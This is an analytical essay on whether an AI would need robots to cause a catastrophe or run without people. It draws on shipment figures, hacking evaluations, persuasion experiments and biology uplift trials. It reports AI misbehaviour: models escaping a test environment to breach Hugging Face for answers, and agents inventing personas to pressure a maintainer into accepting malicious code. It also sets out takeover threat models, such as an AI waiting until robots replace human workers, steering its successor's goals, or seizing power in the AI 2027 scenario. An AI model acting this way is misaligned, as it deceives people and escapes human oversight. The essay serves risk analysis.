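The market research company Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, almost 300% more than a year earlier. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Makers therefore shipped more humanoids in that quarter than in all of 2025, for which another research company, Omdia, counted just over 13,000, as Fortune (2026) reported.

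Other counts differ, partly because there is no standard definition of a humanoid. The highest count, which covers only Chinese companies, comes from a Chinese industry alliance quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The table also includes figures from Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) and Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026).

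| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Humanoids shipped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | First half | 19,100 | ChinaTechNews |
| Counterpoint | First half | over 22,000 | Counterpoint Research |
| IDC | First half | nearly 25,000 | Koetsier |
| Chinese industry alliance | First half | over 30,000 | ChinaTechNews |
| Counterpoint | Third quarter | over 16,000 | Eastmoney |
| Smart Analytics Global | Third quarter | 16,500 | Modern Robotics |

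Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots. Their share of the first half's shipments was 95% by IDC's count and more than 97% according to TechNode (2026). AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 14,300 of the 19,100 robots in the lowest count. The American companies Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025. IDC also gives a lower figure for China, 77.9%. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) puts that share at more than 19,000 robots, which implies about the same world total as IDC's 25,000. Most likely, 77.9% is the share sold inside China and 95% is the share that Chinese companies made.

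Few of these machines do factory work. In April, IDC (2026) reported that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* reports that entertainment brought in 26% of humanoid sales revenue in 2025, data production (robots recording training examples for other robots) 22%, manufacturing 17% and logistics 6%.

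For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13% and warehouses and logistics at 5%. If these are shares of the robots shipped, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses worldwide in those six months. According to TechNode's article on the 19,100 robots, industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, but "commercial" could easily include robots that greet shoppers. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places.

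Forecasters expect much larger numbers. Counterpoint projected more than 50,000 for 2026, and IDC expects over 510,000 a year by 2030. Getting from the first figure to the second would take growth of about 80% a year, far slower than this year's. Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s. Even a million a year would be few compared with the number of people who do physical work, which matters for whether an AI could manage without human workers.

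### How soon will robots get better?

Forecasts of what robots will be able to do differ even more. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in January that humanoids would reach human-level ability this year. With less than a month left, they are nowhere near that level. Elon Musk has said that the public might be able to buy Tesla's Optimus by the end of 2027. Brooks expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years.

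Robots have gained some abilities faster than experts expected. Benjie Holson, the roboticist whose harder tests included cleaning peanut butter off a robot's hand, told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that results came in "so much faster than I was expecting". Robots met his challenges within months, using cameras and no sense of touch, and he has since published harder ones. This counts against Brooks's view that touch is essential. But Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at these tasks only about 52% of the time on average, after extra training on each one, so a robot can complete a task on video long before it can do it reliably every day.

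People who expect rapid progress tend to think software is the main limit. Teleoperation gives them a good argument, since a robot that does a job well under human control must have a body that is good enough for it. In Butter-Bench, people and models had the same robot and the same tools, so the hardware cannot explain why the people did so much better. Yann LeCun also blames software. He said at Davos in January that none of the humanoid companies has any idea how to make the robots smart enough to be useful.

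If software is the limit, stronger AI could remove it quickly, because a company can send a better model to every robot it has already sold. Sometimes robots can improve without a better model. *EmbodiedRSI* (October 2026) left a robot foundation model unchanged and improved only the software that organises its skills. On simulated tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, the resulting system succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 40% for the best alternative.

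The reply is that robotics is many separate problems. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says that construction, surgery and warehouse automation "each requires an entire company". Physical Intelligence opened its models to other companies in October, but its partners still have to train them on recordings of their own jobs. One partner had trouble with an inside-out garment, and another with an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop. Even with a more capable general model, either problem might go unnoticed until a robot ran into it.

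Physical Intelligence is more optimistic, because its partners solved these different problems in much the same way. They recorded demonstrations, trained a model, watched where it failed and used those failures to decide what to record next. After four days, one partner had a robot smoothing the rough edges of small parts. The Toyota Research Institute found something similar when it compared general models given extra training on a task with models trained only on that task. In 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the general models did as well or better on nearly every task.

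So robotics may be many problems that can be solved by the same method. Engineers mostly carry out that method today. If AI systems could do it themselves, they could work on thousands of jobs at once, and Brooks's ten years would look too long. The gains would probably be uneven, as they were in *PyRUA-REAL*, where improving the programs raised success at bowl stacking from 0% to 86% but didn't improve toast making.

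Battery life and price would limit robots even with excellent software. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, and Black notes that Agility Robotics' humanoids still cost too much for most buyers. Robots are already useful in warehouses with charging points and a person on call, where these limits matter least, and they could spread there within a few years. The limits are most serious for a robot that has to find and repair a fault in a building it has never seen. Tests so far are too unlike that job for anyone to predict confidently when robots will be able to do it.

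## Could an AI cause a catastrophe without robots?

Robots are still too few and too clumsy to pose much danger, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could cause a catastrophe without them. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare an AI on a server to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison by giving orders to people outside.

In their view, an AI with internet access can do anything that a hacker or remote worker can do from a computer. It may not even have to pay, trick or blackmail people to get the rest done, because some will help if asked. On a small scale, language models have already planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, which tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back.

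Shahar Avin makes a similar case in a talk reported by Fundación Innovación Bankinter. He expects the danger to come from an AI's ability to plan, persuade and hack, all of which it can do from a data centre. It would also need access to important systems and enough time to learn how to hide its intentions.

The comparison with crime bosses is imperfect because a boss usually has money, loyal associates and a reputation for revenge before he goes to prison, while an AI would have to acquire these over a network. Going to a parade is also free and harms nobody, so it is weak evidence that people would help with a crime.

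### Breaking into computers

Of the ways an AI could cause a catastrophe without robots, breaking into computers needs the least human help and has the strongest evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built as a test. AISI then built harder tests, and two OpenAI models have now beaten the hardest of them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

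Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has strong protections, and its builders did not plant a way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that each model started with a connection to the network but no login. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it had to do its own security research to find a way. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience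 now.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. One important Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked the most recent security updates. A setup error also let the models reach protected parts of the network sooner than AISI intended. Most real companies have bigger networks and rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy didn't include. But an attacker who can try many targets doesn't need to succeed every time. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, and they could all run at once.

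OpenAI's models have also broken into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The research firm Forrester describes how they got out of a restricted test environment and breached the company to get the answers to the test. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model not involved in that breach, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. One way for a model to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

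Breaking into a computer network can have physical effects, because computers already control pumps, valves and switches. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. The AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a network to the industrial controls, and they moved physical equipment. Earlier in the year, a version of Mythos Preview had beaten AISI's simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. On a broad definition, an AI that takes over a pump is physical AI while it controls the pump. But the pump isn't a robot, and it is already installed.

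None of these tests shows that an AI could kill many millions of people by hacking. To do that, it would probably have to cut off power or water across a very large area for weeks, despite engineers' efforts to restore it. That would be hard because different plants use different equipment, some of which people can disconnect from the network and work by hand. An AI could attack again after each repair, which would be much harder to deal with than a single attack. Even so, hacking alone seems more likely to cause a terrible disaster from which people recover than one from which they don't. Hacking may matter more as a way to get other things, since an AI that can break into computers can steal money to pay helpers and secrets to threaten them with.

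### Persuading and hiring people

AI systems are now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

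To help the human side, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI was still more persuasive.

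The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words a message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

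In the last experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to persuade participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Giving up part of a small bonus is very different from risking prison. The participants had also signed up for a paid study and stayed in the conversation for around ten minutes or more, whereas a stranger can delete a long message without reading it. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. So a helper who has to stay committed for a year might need constant persuasion, though an AI could supply it cheaply.

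An AI might be able to get people to help with a harmful plan without much persuasion. People already do jobs for employers they have never met, and most steps in the plan could look like ordinary errands. A courier paid the usual fee has no reason to ask what a parcel is for. The evidence on persuasion is most relevant to helpers who know about the plan.

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people without anyone telling them to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which the agents had access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, they went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only on an isolated system.

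AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases the agents had narrowly failed, and only because someone was alert. The test was unusual in that AISI had disabled some safety filters, and in a number of runs a badly written prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. It is also unclear how far the agents understood that the people were real. The incident still makes it hard to argue that a model would never try to deceive people to complete a task. It also shows that people can stop such attempts, though delivery drivers may be less likely to do so than software maintainers, whose job includes checking what strangers send in.

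### Work in a laboratory

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants" with access to a biology laboratory. A disease spreads by itself, so a few people could in principle use one to kill as many people as an army could.

The assistants would have to be good at laboratory work, or the AI would have to make up for their inexperience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for inexperience. They gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

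Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because novices learn more about handling cells by watching someone do it than by reading instructions.

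The result is less reassuring than it looks because so few people finished. Even if AI help had doubled the odds of finishing, a study of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The people with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The data were also consistent with no benefit, but AI probably did not make success more than 2.6 times as likely. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a novice working in secret would have to find.

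AI help makes a much clearer difference when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions and problems from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a lack of practical skill held the laboratory novices back more than a lack of information did.

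The models in the laboratory study are well over a year old, and nobody has published a trial of that size with newer ones. The best substitute is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, which uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon.

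Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating, again with some uncertainty.

Anthropic kept Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which 32 people used the model on demanding research problems, and 27 of them said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it. But no report from these exercises has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as mistaking a minor variation for a new idea. Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but doubts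 that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. In an outside review of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR writes that Anthropic's rating depends mostly on the model's poor judgement and weak ideas. Developers are working hard to fix those weaknesses for other reasons.

These ratings describe what a model could do for people who want a weapon. The public cannot use the models in that form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the general version has strong biology safeguards and that organisations must apply for access to Mythos. But some of the people who want help already have practical training, and the study of novices offers little reassurance about them. In September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its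 models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

### Why people might be hard to use

People who doubt that an AI could work through humans have a good argument, especially about long and difficult plans. Suppose an AI with no machines of its own tries to release a disease. It has to find people, get them to do months of careful work, and keep all of them quiet. People are slow, and they fall ill, lose interest and misunderstand instructions. The AI can't watch the work directly, so it has to rely on photographs, measurements and what its helpers tell it. If one of them spoils a sample without realising, the AI may not find out until the plan fails.

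Choosing a helper is also difficult for the AI. An untrained person may not suspect anything but will probably fail, as about 95% of the novices did, while a trained biologist could do the work but is much more likely to recognise its purpose. The AI could divide the job so that no one sees all of it, but then it needs more people, and someone still has to put the pieces together.

If the allegations in the lawsuit over Google's Gemini are true, the plan stopped at the step that depended on a person. The man was supposed to destroy a truck at the airport, but he gave up when it did not come, and the chatbot had no other way to act.

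However, the man allegedly did not refuse or call the police. He went where the chatbot sent him and waited, which is worrying if we rely on people to refuse. There was no truck there, so a robot would not have found one either. The case is therefore better evidence that plans fail when an AI misunderstands what is happening in the world than that people will resist harmful instructions.

People who report an AI's request are also a bigger obstacle to it than people who only refuse. As an invented example, suppose that one person in 1,000 would knowingly help with a terrible crime, and that one in 100 would report the request. If an AI asks 3,000 people, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one helper, but it will also cause about 30 reports. People who ignore the message hardly hinder the AI, while a single report could start an investigation. An AI could reduce this risk by asking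 only people who already want the same thing, or by hiding what the work is for. To stop it, the police would have to take a strange report seriously, trace the request to an AI, and get somebody to switch that AI off.

Political leaders responsible for millions of deaths killed hardly any of those people themselves, so a person who does little more than give orders can cause a catastrophe. But these leaders had armies and police forces that could punish anyone who disobeyed. An AI with no such power over its helpers would be in a much weaker position, at least until it had money, followers or allies in government.

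### Where human help is a barrier

An AI that acts alone and wants to kill many millions of people would need human help, which is a real barrier today. Hacking needs few helpers but would probably not be enough, and a biological attack would need skilled people to work in secret for a long time. The barrier depends partly on models' knowledge and judgment, so it will weaken as they improve, even if people stay just as suspicious and clumsy. An AI much cleverer than any person might also find a plan with fewer or easier steps, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Experiments on present models cannot settle whether such a plan exists.

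An AI hardly needs to recruit people or keep them loyal when they start the plan themselves. A group with trained biologists, money and a wish to kill needs knowledge and advice, which an AI can give as text. In this case, the main protections are the safeguards on the model and the difficulty of the work.

It is also weak against a lasting loss of control, because an AI may not need anyone to commit a crime. Avin is most worried about what he calls "prepotent" technology, which becomes so important to society that people cannot remove it without disaster. He gives the internet as an existing example. If an AI ran supply chains, financial markets and parts of government, and people then discovered that it had the wrong goals, they might be unable to switch it off safely. The people who installed it would have been doing their jobs openly, with nothing to refuse or report. Iyad Rahwan of the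 Max Planck Institute for Human Development, who spoke at the same event, fears a slower version in which power passes to systems that nobody understands or questions.

An AI like this would mostly need people not to act in order to stay in place. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could persuade the people who check it. Their experiments resemble that situation more than they resemble recruiting a criminal, because an auditor may well spend fifteen minutes reading an AI's answers and has much less to lose by accepting them than a recruit has by committing a crime.

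Avin's argument is about what could happen, and no experiment comparable to those on hacking and persuasion supports it. People can also depend on a system without permanently losing control of it. Companies and governments could keep older systems ready or switch to a different AI, and people would still have some power over any AI that needed them to maintain its hardware. But switching would be slow and expensive, and competitors who kept using the AI would gain an advantage in the meantime.

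An AI therefore probably doesn't need robots to cause a catastrophe. People could use an AI's advice to cause mass deaths, or hand control of their institutions to an AI, without any robots. Robots come closest to being necessary, and capable ones would make the most difference, when an AI has to carry out a long, secret and highly skilled physical plan against the wishes of nearly everyone.

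## Would an AI need robots to manage without people?

An AI that killed everyone would also lose the people who keep its computers running. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that if this happened in anything like today's world, the AI would probably be doomed too, because people run the power stations and make the chips.

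The need for physical maintenance is the strongest reason to think that robots matter to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Even an AI that could plan, hack and persuade far better than any person would still need somebody or something to replace a burnt-out electrical transformer.

Such an AI lacks self-sufficiency, the ability to keep its power, chips and machines running without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, counts a population of AIs as self-sufficient only if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died. An AI would need much less to keep its existing copies running for just a few years.

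### The work behind a running AI

A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that civilisation depends on maintenance as well as construction. Data centres need electricians and cooling technicians every day. They also depend on a longer chain of people who mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the buildings and power stations that the chips need.

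Some links in this chain need skilled hands much more than others, going by what robots find hard today:

| Link | Work that people do | Need for skilled hands |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Supply fuel, run plants, repair lines and transformers | High, especially for repairs |
| Data centres | Replace failed parts, fix wiring and cooling | High for wiring and cooling, lower for standard parts |
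| Chip factories | Adjust and repair the machines | High for repairs, low for routine handling |
| Mines | Dig, haul, keep the equipment working | Low for digging and hauling, high for repairs |
| Transport | Drive, load, unload, repair vehicles | Low for driving, higher for the rest |
| Robots | Assemble them and replace worn parts | High for repairs |

Every row includes repairs, which often have to be done in cramped or dirty places that nobody has set up for a robot.

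The links would also fail at different speeds. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on, last about five to seven years. If a data centre's chips were evenly mixed in age and each lasted six years, half would still work after three years. But they would be useless without electricity and cooling, which need constant attention. A small number of AIs might run on solar panels for a while. Cotra suggests they could also shrink their software so that more copies fit on the surviving chips. Eventually, though, they would need new chips.

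Making new chips takes knowledge as well as dexterity. In a debate with Cotra about AI self-sufficiency, Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. The remaining people would be held back even though they have capable hands, so robots with perfect hands would not be enough either.

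Nobody has counted how many people the whole chain needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems going. Lee adds that the work is scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the job that its machines can't.

### A reason to wait

Suppose an AI has a goal that would take centuries to achieve, would kill everyone if that helped, and knows it still depends on human workers. Killing them would end its plans within weeks or months, so it has a good reason to wait until it has robots that can take over their work.

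So the shortage of capable robots gives people some protection, even from an AI whose goal is to kill them. That protection weakens whenever robots take over another job that the AI needs people to do. Companies can weaken it without intending to or even knowing it, by installing robots because they are cheaper than staff.

AI Impacts says an AI could practise the necessary skills before it attacked, but people would detect this much more easily than a hidden goal, since it is hard to make chips or run a power grid in secret. That seems right for an AI acting on its own, but not for one that practises as part of a company's business. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it. An AI that ran a chip factory for a paying customer would learn everything it needed in full view, and its owners would report the results to shareholders as a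 success.

The incentive to wait also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. An AI that treats people well while it needs them may have good aims, or it may be waiting until it no longer does, and its behaviour would look the same in both cases.

Waiting is risky for the AI, however. Developers replace their models every few months, so it might be replaced before the robots are ready. If it expects its successor to have different goals, it might act early, with a worse chance of success, or try to make sure the successor shares its goals. Researchers would have some chance of noticing an attempt to influence the successor, because developers test new models before releasing them.

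An AI's need for human workers also gives other people only limited protection. The tens of millions of workers who might be enough are less than 1% of the world's population, so in principle an AI could spare them and kill many of the others. In practice, these workers eat food that other people grow, and most of them would stop coming to work if their families were dying. Killing that many people would probably break the supply chain the AI depends on, but a smaller catastrophe that killed many millions might not.

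### Ways round the dependence

An AI could keep people working instead of replacing them with robots. AI Impacts doubts that it could enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills, because they are spread across many countries and have different loyalties. Paying them would be easier. Most people who repair power lines have never met the power company's owners, and they might keep doing the repairs if an AI quietly controlled the company and they still got paid. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical jobs.

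In that case, people would have lost control of the future even though robots hadn't replaced them. The workers would still have some power because they could all stop work together, but doing so would also cut off their own electricity.

This power matters less the fewer people an AI needs. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled people keeping an AI population running, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI told them what to do. Lee thought that a thousand was far too few and that people would not put up with it, but he agreed that this kind of arrangement would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. Coercing tens of millions of people would be hard, but coercing a few hundred would be much easier, and some might volunteer.

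An AI might also misjudge how much it depends on people. A system capable of killing everyone would probably know that it needs electricity, but it might wrongly believe that it could learn to fix a chip-making machine from the manuals. AI Impacts says a careful AI would not risk its future on skills it had not tested. If an AI did take that risk and failed, it would still have killed everyone, and it would stop working a few years later.

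An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that the usual reason for expecting an AI to seize power is that it has long-term goals, and such an AI would normally want to survive to pursue them. An AI without long-term goals has less reason to avoid its own destruction, but also less reason to attack. This is a fair answer for a misaligned AI acting by itself, but it doesn't address misuse, because a group that used an AI to help spread a disease would not mind if the AI stopped working afterwards.

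A commenter on the essay objects that AI Impacts never seriously tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so missed obvious ways to make it easier. The commenter still accepts that an AI would need people for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long.

The most speculative alternative to robots is tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories until they have produced such machines. Living cells already reproduce in hours from common materials, but nobody has made cells that build computers. Lee thinks a clever enough AI would probably find a way, though it might take decades. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* predicts that this infrastructure would have to grow to about the size of the whole world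 economy, which would be difficult to hide.

Even if an AI could eventually rely on biological machines, it would first need people or ordinary robots to do its laboratory work. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI companies might supply the robots by putting their AI systems in charge of whole fleets.

### How long people will be needed

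Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10–20%. His middle estimate is 50 years.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether the problem with today's humanoids is their brains or their bodies. Cotra thinks it is mostly their brains, which stronger AI could fix. Lee thinks good enough bodies are also a long way off, because of the hands and because the robots wear out. He says a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. He also recalls visiting a university six years earlier to see small delivery robots that worked well, and writing that they would soon be everywhere. The company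 has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not widespread.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last few per cent of the work. Lee expects companies to bolt a specialised robot to the floor, let it do 95–99% of a job, and hire a person to carry parts to it and fix it. This is usually cheaper than buying a humanoid, so companies may have little reason to replace the last person. Cotra expects robots to learn the odd jobs together, much as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at about the same time because developers trained them on a bit of everything.

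The past year's progress in AI software does little to settle this question. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But Lee's forecast is long even though he has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive ability within ten years. A humanoid robot that worked for years with only cheap repairs would be better evidence against him. He has also named a shortcut that would prove him wrong sooner. If robots were cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

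### Robots that build robots

AI systems could become self-sufficient quickly if robots helped to make more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a possible "industrial explosion", in which growth in physical production accelerates rapidly once robots can build more robots and factories.

Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages in the automation of physical work. First, AI tells each human worker what to do and how to do it better. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, but the number of workers limits the gain. Next, robots replace the workers, and factories run by themselves. They estimate that the robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with present-day physical technology. Finally, molecular-scale machines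 might copy themselves in days or weeks. This estimate is much less certain than the one for robots because it relies on comparisons with living things and on past trends in manufacturing.

The middle stage matters most for self-sufficiency. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tests it with data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore it takes to make aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

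Suppose an economy has only one kind of machine, and 100 of them can build 110 new ones in a year while 10 wear out. At the end of the year there are 200, and if they all do the same work, there will be 400 a year later. With 402 industries the calculation is harder, because steel, electricity and machine tools all have to grow together. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

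Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its physical output about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are no use without extra workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. If the automated economy spent half its output on people, it would still double every 20 months.

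An economy run by robots would grow slowly at first, because hardly any of the robots exist yet. In Binder's model of the build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Oil would run short, but other minerals would not. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

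All of this assumes AI that can do any job a person can, including controlling machinery. Binder thinks the control is what has been missing. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. The hook is good evidence that robots don't need hands like ours, though its wearer can still feel the pull of the cable. Binder is less convincing on cost. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker day and night pays for itself in six weeks, but only if it works at the person's speed and doesn't break. At a fifth of that speed, it would still be an excellent investment, paying for itself in about 30 weeks before repair costs.

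He answers the problem of the last few tasks by arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone could move to the remaining tasks. This is a good reason to think that a few hard-to-automate jobs would not prevent explosive growth. But that economy would still stop if the people disappeared, so an AI running industries 20 times the size of today's could still have a reason to keep people alive and working.

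### The robot economy in "AI 2027"

The best-known story of an industrial explosion is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the version that ends badly, a misaligned AI persuades the American government in 2028 that it needs new weapons to keep up with China. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production. High pay attracts many workers, and the AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to guide them through every detail of building the factories. Most of the new industrial capacity is used to expand production further.

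By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. This economy would double in about a year on its own, and it grows faster by trading with the rest of the world. By 2030, it has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI could have attempted a coup in 2027 but thought it too risky. Now it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

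In the scenario, the AI needs robots only to kill the survivors, not to kill most people, but it still waits about two and a half years, until it no longer needs people for anything. Meanwhile, most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and most people conclude that the AI is safe.

The AI Futures Project supports its growth rate by noting that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is weak because a car factory doesn't make its own machine tools or steel. Binder's tables include all the suppliers and give a similar figure, which is a better reason to take it seriously.

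The starting date is harder to defend. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 240 times the number of humanoids that makers will ship in 2026. To reach that rate by the end of 2028, output would have to double every three months. The scenario includes other kinds of robots, and the world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, but most of those are vacuum cleaners.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount predicted in the scenario for five months later. These comparisons are mainly about software. If the software arrives on time and the robots are late, a misaligned AI would depend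 on people for longer than it does in the scenario.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which describes what it thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and negotiate severe limits on both AI and robot production. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. Binder doubts that limits on robots would hold for long, because any country that allowed robots would become vastly richer within a few years.

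### From 50,000 humanoids to 10 million

Makers will ship roughly 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. To reach ten million a year, output would have to grow 200-fold, which is about 7.6 doublings. That would take about 3.8 years if output quadrupled every year, or 7.6 years if it doubled every year.

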